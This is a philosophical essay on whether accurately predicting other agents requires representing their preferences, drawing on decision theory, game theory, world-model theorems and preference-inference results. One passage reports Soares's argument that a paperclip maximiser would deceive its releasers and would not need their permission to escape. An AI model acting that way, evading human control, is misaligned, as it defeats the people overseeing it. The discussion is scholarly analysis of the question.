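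A moral realist can say that Jane has missed a different sort of fact. One commenter in the exchange argued that if harming cows is in fact bad, then epistemic rationality requires Jane to believe it. It seems fairly uncontroversial that someone who correctly believes an act is bad should not do it, other things being equal. The first commenter to answer Pearce objected that this shows only that we should believe moral facts *if* there are any. Pearce would have to show that moral facts exist and include the one about cows.

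Even if he could, the belief that harming cows is bad would still enter Jane's calculation through P, like her belief about what the cow wants. Let *r* be her probability that ordering the burger is wrong. If she cares only about her dinner, *r* makes no difference. But suppose she also wants to avoid doing wrong, and doing wrong would lower her utility by *m* units. The burger is then worth 10 − *rm* to her. If *m* is 20, she orders the substitute once *r* is above 5%, but only because she already wanted to avoid doing wrong.

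Some philosophers would object that *r* and *m* are not independent, because nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at least slightly reluctant to do it. They have to explain away people who seem to hold moral beliefs and not care, perhaps by saying that when these people call an act wrong, they only mean that others call it wrong. Their opponents think that these people really do hold moral beliefs and not care, and that wanting to do right is a common desire that a person could lack.

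A realist can avoid this dispute about psychology by starting from a stronger belief. Suppose Jane believes that, all things considered, she ought to order the substitute. If she orders the burger anyway, she acts against her own judgment, and many philosophers would call that irrational whatever she desires. This is probably the best argument for the weighing claim, but it applies only to someone who has already concluded that she ought to spare the cow. An egoist can accept that the cow's death is bad and deny that she ought to do anything about it. To show that this denial is a mistake, the realist needs more than further knowledge about cows.

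Yudkowsky accepted that some moral claims are true, including the claim that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips. But he thought "better" refers to a standard that people care about and other minds may not. A machine could apply the standard correctly without caring about the answer, just as he could work out which of two factories would make more paperclips without wanting either factory.

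Bostrom considers the possibility most favourable to the moral realist, that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully comprehends them is motivated to act on them. He suggests that an agent could still be extremely intelligent if it lacked the faculty for comprehending them. This preserves the orthogonality thesis, but it partly concedes the realist's point because the agent would be missing a fact. The agent's predictions might be no less accurate, since it could predict what moral people would do from their beliefs about right and wrong, whether or not it understood what made those beliefs true.

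### Jill's pension

Pearce denied that his argument needed moral facts, and used retirement saving as an example. Young Jill is wondering whether to raid her savings. She can't feel how much her older self would mind being destitute, but if she is rational she takes that preference into account, and she doesn't have to be a moral realist to do so. Pearce asked why she should treat other people's preferences differently, since she can't feel those either.

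Thomas Nagel had developed this parallel between prudence and altruism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A prudent woman treats the fact that she will need money later as a reason to save now, even if she feels no desire to save. Nagel thought she can do this because she sees the present as only one time among others, all equally real. An altruist, he argued, similarly sees herself as only one person among others who are equally real. Someone who denied that other people's needs gave her any reason to act would fail to see herself this way and would be a kind of solipsist in practice.

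Nagel's argument comes close to making indifference a mistake about the world. But Jane can fully accept that the cow's terror is as real as her own hunger and still think that each creature's needs give reasons mainly to that creature. Nagel later retreated from the strongest form of the argument.

Sidgwick had used the same parallel against the egoist. If the egoist may ask why he should give up his happiness for someone else's greater happiness, we may ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. But Sidgwick did not think this refuted egoism. In a passage Petersen quotes, he called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and he could not see how to prove that it should make no difference to what a person ultimately has reason to pursue.

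The usual reply to Nagel relies on that distinction. If Jill saves her money, she will have it when she is old, whereas nobody will ever compensate Jane for giving up her burger.

Parfit tried to show that the distinction is less deep than it seems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he discussed a man whose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. Neither has a better claim than the other to be him, yet it would be strange for him to dread the operation as much as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is being psychologically connected to someone in the future, and this comes in degrees. Jill at 25 may have little in common with Jill at 80, so saving for her old age looks more like giving money to another person than she had supposed.

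If Jill is convinced, she could start to care about other people as she cares about the pensioner, or she could care less about the pensioner, who now seems almost a stranger. Accurate beliefs about personal identity are compatible with both reactions. Jane has no psychological connection to the cow, so even on Parfit's view she has some grounds for caring more about her own future.

People also have a practical reason to be prudent that does not apply to altruism. Hortense had to fight her Tuesday self because that self would control her body and could cancel the surgery, whereas the cow can't cancel Jane's order. And maximising expected utility doesn't require even prudence. If young Jill knows exactly how poor she will be but gives it no weight, her utility function counts only the present, and she maximises it by raiding her savings. The comparison with prudence therefore helps Pearce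 only if something besides accuracy makes prudence rational.

### An equal chance of being the cow

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to get impartial choices out of a self-interested person. He asked what someone would choose for a society if she did not know which member she was going to be and had an equal chance of being each of them. If there are *n* members, she values each option at

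(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / *n*,

which is the members' average utility. When the number of members is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total, so she chooses what a utilitarian would choose.

Harsanyi was writing about people, but the calculation also works for Jane and the cow. If Jane has an equal chance of being herself or the cow, the burger is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−500) = −245 to her, and the substitute is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5. She therefore orders the substitute even if she cares only about herself.

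To make this calculation, Jane has to know what the cow wants and how much. But she also has to use a probability that she knows to be wrong. Let *q* be her probability of being the cow. The burger then beats the substitute by

10(1 − *q*) − 500*q* − 9(1 − *q*) = 1 − 501*q*,

so she prefers the burger whenever *q* is less than 1/501. A chance of only 0.2% that she was the cow would be enough to put her off it. But Jane is sitting at a table reading a menu, and her *q* is zero. In this model she becomes impartial by setting aside something she knows, not by learning anything new.

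That is no objection to Harsanyi, who was trying to explain what it means to judge a society from a moral point of view. An examiner who wants to be fair may cover the candidates' names before marking their essays. This precaution is sensible only because she already wanted to be fair, and it doesn't teach her anything about the essays.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that requires no pretence about who anyone is. Suppose each member's preferences and an overall ranking for the group all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the overall ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. However, these assumptions don't fix the weights. Jane's selfish ranking satisfies them, with a weight of 1 for herself and 0 for the cow. We can exclude it by also requiring the overall ranking to favour anything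 that benefits one member and leaves the others indifferent. But if we impose that requirement on Jane's own choices, we are simply telling her to give the cow some weight.

### Cooperating with someone who thinks the same way

Even someone who cares only about her own payoff may have a reason to give another's preferences weight. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs look like this:

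| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

The other player's payoffs follow the same pattern. Whatever the other does, she gets more by defecting, and a causal decision theorist says that she should defect, because her choice can't affect the other player's. But suppose the two reason in much the same way. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence about what the other will do. If *p* is the probability that the other chooses as she does, then

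EU(cooperate) = 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

EU(defect) = 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If she is 90% sure that the other will choose as she does, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

To cooperate, the agent has to know what the other player wants, since otherwise she couldn't tell which act would be a favour. So she represents the other player's preference and acts to satisfy it. But this is not moral regard, because she does it for her own payoff and would stop if *p* fell to 60%.

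Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies this kind of reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality, to beings we will never meet. If the universe is large enough, or there are many universes, some distant civilisations probably contain agents who reason as we do. Suppose they care about beautiful landscapes everywhere, and we care about preventing pain everywhere. If we protect some landscapes here for their sake, this makes it more likely that they are preventing some pain there for ours, even though we never communicate. On this view, self-interested reasoning could lead someone to take a very wide range of values into account, but she would have to estimate what these strangers want without observing them.

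Nate Soares, who works on a related family of decision theories, warns against concluding that agents who reason like this will be kind. He argues that a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, so it would not leave humanity a few stars out of a spirit of cooperation, as some people hope. If it played the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would defect for a payoff of 5 instead of 3, because the rock can't respond to what it does.

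People could trade with such a machine only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would really keep its side of the bargain, which would require understanding its mind very well. If they release it because they guess it has a decent chance of being honest, they would also have released a dishonest machine that looked the same to them, so the machine gains nothing by being honest. Soares expects that a powerful machine wouldn't need their permission anyway.

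Soares allows that an agent like this might cooperate with the rock if others would punish it for exploiting the rock. Suppose that 10% of the players it meets are rocks, and that the rest cooperate only with agents who cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs above, an agent who cooperates with everyone always gets 3. An agent who exploits the rocks gets 5 from each of them but only 1 from everyone else, an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Exploiting rocks gives a higher average than cooperating only when rocks make up more than half of the players. Soares doubts that the universe contains enough powerful agents who would defend rocks.

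The cow is in much the same position as the rock. She does not reason as Jane does, so Jane's choice is no evidence of what the cow will do, and the cow has no way to reward Jane for ordering the substitute. A purely self-interested Jane would spare the cow only if other agents cared about cows and had something to offer. Jane would then be giving weight to those agents' preferences, and would order the burger if they stopped caring about cows.

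## Theorems on predicting other agents and inferring what they want

An agent that lives among cows, drivers or other diners has to predict them, even when it has nothing to gain by trading with them, as with Jane and the cow. If predicting others well required information about what they want, the representation claim, which is the first step of Pearce's argument, would be true. Some theorems show what a successful agent must have learned about its surroundings, and others show how much an observer can learn about what an agent wants by watching it.

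### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at reaching many different multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states. At each moment the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

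The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, or about whether it satisfies the axioms of rational choice. Anyone who can give this agent different goals and watch what it does can then work out each transition probability. If the true probability is *P*, the estimate will be wrong by at most

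√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 51 and no avoidable failures (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent had only half the best possible chance of success, this bound would rise to about 0.14. The bound shrinks towards zero as goal depth increases.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a farm robot can rattle a bucket of feed, and each rattle brings the cow to the gate with a probability of 0.7. The robot can pursue either of two goals, and its first action commits it to one. It achieves the first goal if the cow comes at most *r* times in ten rattles, and the second if she comes more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success, so a good robot picks it. When *r* is 7, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. From the switching point, we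 can infer that the cow comes about seven times in ten. The robot may not store a table of probabilities, but it must encode this information in some form to choose so well.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents they had trained in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Some of the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The average error of the reconstruction was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

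A related theorem, proved by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions the best controller of a system responds to each state in a fixed way. Richens and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than what the theorem is supposed to show, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Conant and Ashby interpreted the controller's fixed response as a model, but by that standard a controller that did the same thing whatever happened could count as a model too.

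The new theorem does not apply to agents that have only immediate goals. If the robot only wants the cow at the gate in the next moment, it has to know that rattling the bucket works better than shouting, but not whether the chances are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, no one can use its choices to put useful limits on any of the probabilities.

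Even far-sighted agents can be ignorant of rare events. If the cow kicks one time in a hundred, the formula for a depth of 51 allows an error of 0.02, twice the true probability, so the robot could be very good at its job without knowing that cows kick.

### Goals about things the agent cannot see

Richens and colleagues considered only agents that see everything, but what others want is usually hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions that the agent sees everything and that it never acts at random. An agent that randomises must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two goals every time, which gives at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good only at goals that offer two alternatives,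 which are far fewer than the goals in the original theorem.

Cifuentes's result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, including the ones the agent can't tell apart. An agent may achieve such a goal without noticing. To choose well between two such goals, it still has to know which is more likely to succeed, so it needs the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

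He does not discuss preferences, but his point applies to them. Suppose the cow's contentment is a hidden state. A robot that was very good at long sequences of goals such as "make the cow content, then bring her to the gate" must have learned how its actions affect her contentment. A robot whose goals concerned only where the cow was standing might not have to learn this. So whether a capable agent must represent what others want may depend on whether its goals already refer to what they want. This does not help Pearce, because he thought that understanding the cow would change an agent's goals, whereas here the robot has to understand the cow because of the goals it already has.

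### The cow as part of the scenery

The tasks in the proof by Richens and colleagues involve only one agent. Other agents can be part of the environment, but they appear in that agent's model only as more transition probabilities. For example, the robot's model contains the fact that the cow comes to the bucket seven times in ten. This is a behaviour rule, and as long as it stays correct, adding that the cow comes because she wants the feed would not improve any prediction.

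A more detailed model might contain more. If the cow comes nine times in ten at dawn but only twice in ten just after a meal, a good model has to include when she last ate. It then carries some information about her hunger, in roughly the weak sense in which Dennett's Martians represent a broker's desires. But the robot could have this information without treating the cow as something that wants anything. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem supports no deeper claims about what an agent knows.

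They also suggest that the theorem might explain how animals came to have world models. Some biologists think that the demands of social life drove the evolution of intelligence, but the tasks in the proof are simple navigation tasks that a solitary animal could face. If that suggestion about the theorem is right, an animal could have a detailed and accurate world model before it had to work out what another animal wanted.

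The theorem's most important assumption for predicting other agents is that the environment's probabilities never change. This assumption is common. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) also takes the dynamics of each environment to be fixed, although they may differ between environments. The assumption is reasonable for falling objects and fairly reasonable for cows, but less so for people, who often change what they do when their circumstances change.

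### A toll on road A

A driver always takes road A to work because it is 10 minutes quicker than road B. Both roads are free. After watching 500 trips, an observer can predict with some confidence that she will take A tomorrow. Then the government announces a £3 toll on road A.

None of the 500 trips involved a toll, so the observer can't use them to predict whether she will pay this one. But if he knows she values a minute at £0.20, he can predict her choice. The 10 minutes she would save by paying are worth 10 × £0.20 = £2 to her, which is less than the £3 toll, so she will switch to road B. If the toll were £1.50, she would pay it.

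He could not have learned from her trips that she values a minute at £0.20, since she would have taken A whether she valued it at a penny or at £5. He needs other evidence, such as her paying £1.90 for a parking space that saves her a 10-minute walk but refusing to pay £2.10. Even then, he has to assume that a minute in the car is worth as much to her as a minute on foot.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this problem for economic forecasting. Forecasters predicted the effects of new policies using equations fitted to past data. Lucas objected that these equations summarised how people had chosen to act under the old policies, and that people would choose differently under new ones. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, so a government might try to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they would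 allow for it in wages and prices, and the old relationship could disappear. Lucas wanted forecasters to start from things that policy does not change, such as people's tastes, and work out how people with those tastes would respond to a new policy.

This argument supports the representation claim much better than the theorem about competent agents does. But it assumes that wants are more stable than behaviour, which is not always true. If the driver starts a job where she must arrive exactly on time, a minute may become worth £0.40 to her, and she will pay the toll after all. We need experiments to find out how often preferences are stable enough to improve real forecasts.

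A behaviourist could reply that the observer has merely found a better behaviour rule, that the driver pays to save time when it costs less than 20 pence a minute. On the choice-based view of preference, this pattern *is* her preference, so the two sides have little to disagree about. To predict her well, the observer needs something that works like a price on her time, not just a list of the roads she has taken. But the observer can use that price without any idea of how being stuck in traffic feels to her.

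### Why knowing the goal may not be enough

The observer must also know what the driver believes. A driver who has not heard about the toll will not avoid road A because of it, whatever value she puts on her time.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine a case in which the observer knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve and still can't predict it. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to get the best results on average. It has learned precisely what each treatment does for its present patients, and the observer has the same data. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. In the example, two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit all the data equally well:

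| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, on either belief | 40% | 60% |
| Patients taking the drug, on the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| Patients taking the drug, on the second belief | 80% | 40% |

An AI that holds the first belief will prescribe treatment 1 to the new patients, and one that holds the second will prescribe treatment 0. The observer does not know which belief the AI holds, because until now both beliefs have led to the same decisions.

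Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Only 40% of the present patients had healthy blood pressure, so nobody knows how the other 60% would respond if they had it too. Treatment 1 succeeded in all of that 40%, so in the worst case it will work for 40% of the new patients. Treatment 0 succeeded in half of them, or 20% of the total, so in the best case it will work for 20% + 60% = 80%. Since the worst case for treatment 1 is not better than the best case for treatment 0, the AI might still prefer treatment 0. There would be much less uncertainty if nearly all the present patients had had healthy blood pressure.

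The same is true of the toll. If road A had sometimes charged £1 and sometimes £4, the observer could have learned most of what he needed from the driver's past trips, without a theory of what she wanted. Knowing her preferences helps him most when the new situation is unlike any he has seen.

Knowing an agent's preferences can also help an observer learn about the rest of the world. Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, note that in many systems for predicting what people will do, a human expert enters the probability of each action. They prefer to give the system an agent's preferences and let it calculate what a rational agent would do. In their example, the United States gives its troops an anthrax vaccine without controlled studies of how well it works, and Iraq may have tested it. If Iraq buys anthrax to attack those troops, that is evidence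 that the vaccine is less effective. An analyst can draw this conclusion only if she has some idea of what Iraq wants the anthrax for. Similarly, an observer who knows that the driver hates wasting time, and sees her turn onto road B on a morning before the toll, can guess that road A is blocked. A behaviour rule could support the same guess, but only after the driver had met enough roadblocks for the observer to notice the connection.

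### Players who ignore each other's payoffs

The driver was responding to a toll that did not depend on what she did. When several people adjust to each other, what one of them should do can depend on what the others want.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule for adjusting a player's strategy "uncoupled" if it depends only on what everyone is currently doing and on that player's own payoffs, not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no set of uncoupled rules leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one equilibrium.

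One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan invented. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each go to either the north café or the south café every day. Ann wants to avoid Bob, Bob wants to avoid Carl, and Carl wants to avoid Ann. Each gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. In the only equilibrium, each goes north half of the time.

Now suppose that Carl likes the north café a little better, so that avoiding Ann is worth 1.1 to him there and 1 in the south. In the new equilibrium, Bob and Carl still go north half of the time, but Ann goes north 1.1/2.1 = 52.4% of the time, because Carl is indifferent between the cafés only at that frequency. Ann's equilibrium strategy has changed although her payoffs have not.

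Suppose Bob and Carl each go north 50% of the time and Ann goes north 52.4% of the time. If Carl prefers the north café, they are in equilibrium, so a rule that leads to equilibrium must keep Ann at 52.4%. If he has no such preference, the rule should move her back towards 50%. But an uncoupled rule ignores Carl's payoffs, so if it keeps her at 52.4% in the first case, it also does so in the second.

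The same argument applies to any small deviation by Ann, Bob or Carl. So in the original game, no player corrects their own small deviation while the other two stay at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable only if the rates at which the players correct their own deviations add up to more than zero. They add up to exactly zero, so some small disturbance will grow.

The theorem applies when the players adjust their strategies smoothly, continuously and without randomness, and remember nothing about the past except what the current strategies reflect. Their rules for adjusting must also work across a range of similar games, since a rule designed for one game could have the answer built in. Hart and Mas-Colell did not need to assume that the players were rational or irrational in any particular way.

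The result is quite sensitive to its conditions, so it does not show that agents who live among others must represent what the others want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and have some memory. Where there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough. A player repeats her move if nobody changed moves between the last two rounds and she could not have done better by changing hers. Otherwise she picks a move at random. Eventually the players will happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, and then they will stay there. Nobody has to know anything about anyone else's payoffs, though reaching the equilibrium could take a very long time.

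Some uncoupled rules always lead to a different kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium, as Hart and Mas-Colell note. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a shared signal had recommended a move to each of them, and nobody would gain by disobeying. Traffic lights are the usual example. Hart and Mas-Colell propose, not quite seriously, a conservation law for coordination, under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it.

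Another exception is the two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss and uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibrium. This exception is easier to reconcile with the representation claim, because a player who knows the game is zero-sum can infer her opponent's payoffs from her own.

Failing to reach equilibrium is different from having a false belief, since Ann may know exactly how often Carl goes north today. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that if rational players each know their own payoffs and what the others will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them needs to know what the others want. Ann does need information about Carl's payoffs to reach equilibrium by a smooth adjustment without memory, but this is a narrow use for it.

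### One cake-eater, three explanations

The observer in the toll example learned what the driver wanted from how she paid for parking, by assuming she was acting sensibly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

They describe a person with a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action he might take in each situation, according to how much he wants it. The planner turns these rewards into behaviour and contains all his rationality and irrationality. They also give the observer a great advantage by assuming she already knows exactly what the person will do in every situation. She only has to divide this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

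Suppose a man eats cake whenever someone offers him a slice. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and wants cake | 1 | 0 | He takes the option with the highest reward | He eats |
| He is perversely irrational and wants to avoid cake | −1 | 0 | He takes the option with the lowest reward | He eats |
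| He is a creature of habit and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | He eats cake whatever the rewards are | He eats |

Any reward function fits his behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. The proof is that a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two milder problems. First, a person's choices don't determine the scale of their rewards, just as Jane's didn't determine the scale of her utilities, but this doesn't affect how the person ranks outcomes. Second, one situation may reveal too little about a rational person's rewards, but the observer can solve this by watching the person in enough different situations. The cake-eater poses a more serious problem, because the observer has already seen everything he would ever do and the three explanations still fit.

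Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work for inferring what an agent wants. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the correct explanation is that the man likes cake, would rather be thin, eats more when he is anxious, and underestimates how much he will regret it. A program that contains this fairly long explanation can calculate what he will do in any situation. With a few more lines, it can relabel the result as either a habit with no reward attached or the behaviour of a rational man whose only wish is to do exactly what he does. So the explanations in the table are never much more complex than the correct one, and they are among the simplest that fit.

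Any explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, because adding one minus sign to the rewards and another to the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. An observer who relied on simplicity alone could not tell whether the man loved cake or hated it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is much more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would mislead the observer. A sensible explanation would have to state the strength of each of the man's biases. For example, experiments found that an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a full record of someone's behaviour does not determine which of his choices are mistakes.

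Another weakness is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but their requirement seems modest.

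The theorem leaves open whether a predictor needs information about the man's taste for cake. The program that describes him as a creature of habit, as constructed here, works out his habits by running the correct explanation and then changing the label, so it still uses what we would normally call his liking for cake to predict him. This supports a weak version of the representation claim, on which a short and accurate model of the man contains *something* that corresponds to his preferences. But we can't tell from the model's predictions which part of it is a preference, or whether he likes or dislikes cake.

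### Telling the explanations apart

More observations would help distinguish ordinary versions of the three explanations. If the baker puts too much salt in the cake, a man who eats it for the taste will stop, while a man who eats it out of habit may carry on for a while. But a defender of the habit theory can still say that the man had one habit of eating sweet cake and another of refusing salty cake. Asking him doesn't settle the question either, because his answer is also behaviour. If he says he loves cake, he may hate it and be as bad at stating his wishes as at acting on them.

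The usual solution is to assume people are roughly rational. Many researchers assume that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so he usually picks the better option but sometimes picks the worse one. Under this assumption, if the man takes cake over fruit 88% of the time, cake is worth about 2 units more to him, because *e*²/(*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88. If we assumed instead that he favoured the worse option to the same degree, the same figure would make cake worth about 2 units less.

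This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Under it, a chess player who always falls for the same trap appears to like falling into it. Researchers have dealt with some cases by including a particular bias, such as impatience, in the model and inferring its strength together with the person's preferences. But they first have to decide that impatience is a bias rather than a strong preference for having things now.

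Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. These concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can infer them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Dennett's intentional stance starts from one of these assumptions, that the agent is rational.

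The theorem is only about behaviour, so evidence from inside the man's head might help. If a neuroscientist found that his brain assigns a value to each dish and selects the dish with the highest value, she would have good reason to reject the habit theory. To reject the perverse theory, she would also have to show that a high value means he wants the dish rather than dreads it. She might notice that the same signal accompanies wanting in her own brain, and assume that he is built the same way. This assumption is sensible for another person, and probably for a cow, but less so for a machine.

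Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's view that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, at least for a mentalist, who thinks that what a person wants is a fact about them like any other. On this view, the problem is that the person's behaviour does not reveal that fact.

If no evidence or assumption decided between the three explanations, mentalists and behaviourists would disagree about what an accurate model of the man was. A mentalist would say that at most one explanation is correct, so a model could predict everything he did and still be wrong about him. A behaviourist would say that the explanations describe the same pattern in different ways, with no further fact to get wrong, so a model that used any of them would be equally accurate. A more moderate view is that an accurate model fits both the behaviour and the assumptions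 that people share. This is probably how most of us use the word "accurate", but a mind that did not share our assumptions would have made no mistake by its own standards.

Pearce needs the mentalist's answer, on which an agent that mistook the cow's terror for desire would have a false belief. But the agent might never discover this mistake by checking its predictions. The theory that the cow wants to be killed but is hopelessly bad at bringing it about is absurd, yet it predicts every step she takes away from the slaughterman and is hardly more complicated than the truth. Natural selection does not obviously rule the theory out, since selection acts on behaviour, and such a cow would behave the same as any other.

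Which theory is right doesn't matter for predicting what the cow will do, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help her. If Jane accepted the absurd theory and gave the cow's preferences full weight, she would order the burger for the cow's sake.

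## Tests of whether prediction needs preferences

An observer who already knew everything a cow would ever do could predict her behaviour without working out what she wants. But real forecasters have seen people in only a few situations and have to predict what they will do in others. If knowing what people want helps, it should help mainly when conditions change, as they did for the driver who faced a toll. The economist Daniel McFadden tested this in the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building a railway that nobody had ridden yet.

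### The railway

The railway was Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART. Access Magazine (2016) reports that McFadden's projection of its ridership was about half of BART's own. McFadden explains in Access Magazine that planners in 1970 mostly used gravity models, in which the number of trips between two districts rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. These models summarise how many people go where without explaining why, and McFadden found that they were of little use for a rerouted bus line or a new railway.

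McFadden modelled individual travellers instead. He used the same formula as the researchers who infer what someone like the cake-eater wants, with the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. But he attributed the variation in people's choices to differences in taste, not to mistakes. In his model, an option's value depends on things like the fare and walking time, and he estimated the weight of each from surveys of commuters.

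Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes one such model, which he estimated from 771 workers before BART was running. The workers disliked a minute of walking about as much as losing 2.4 minutes' wages, and a minute on the bus about as much as losing 0.9 minutes' wages. None of them had taken BART to work, but the model could assign a value to a BART journey because it also consists of walking, waiting, sitting and paying.

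Under the familiar conditions, the model predicted the right means of transport for 68% of these workers. That is only 12 percentage points better than guessing that everyone drove alone, which would have been right for 56%.

The real test was predicting how people would travel under changed conditions, after BART opened. According to McFadden, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus.

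Train's results show how large the first of those errors was. He applied his model to a sample of workers from after the opening and compared its predictions with what they did:

| How people got to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drove alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Shared a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% |

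Overall, the model predicted that 12.3% of these workers would take BART, but only 6.8% did. This is not much better than the official forecast. Nearly all of the error was in predicting how many would walk to the station, and only four workers in the sample did so.

Train then removed those four people and the option of walking to BART, and recalculated the shares. The predicted share for BART became 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%, the same as McFadden's figures. If that is not a coincidence, the famous forecast leaves out the part that failed, and the reason for leaving it out emerged only after BART began running.

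Train considered several explanations for the failure. One is a weakness in the formula, which fixes the ratio between any two options whatever else is available. Suppose 60% of commuters drive and 40% take the bus, and the city adds a tram that is just like the bus. Most drivers would presumably go on driving. But the formula keeps drivers and bus passengers in the ratio of 3 to 2 and gives the tram as many passengers as the bus, so the share of drivers falls to 60/140, or 43%. Train tried two models without this weakness. They still overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original.

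He thought bad data on walking times was partly to blame. He also found that something he had not measured put people off walking to BART. Many stations stood among car parks, which are unpleasant to walk through, but he found no significant difference between how much people minded a minute's walk to BART and a minute's walk to a bus.

A model of what commuters wanted could produce a forecast for a railway that did not yet exist, but it missed a preference that nobody had yet had a chance to reveal. Comparing it with the official forecast is not a fair test of whether modelling preferences improves prediction because, according to McFadden, the official figure was only loosely based on a gravity model and partly reflected boosterism.

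### Paying families to send children to school

A better test compares the forecast with the results of a randomised experiment, which separates the policy's effect from other changes that happened at the same time. In the late 1990s Mexico began Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children went to school. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages and used the remaining villages as a comparison.

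The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used this experiment in a 2006 study. Using only data from before the payments began, they estimated a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether to keep their children in school. They then used the model to predict the effects of the payments and compared its predictions with the difference between the two groups of villages.

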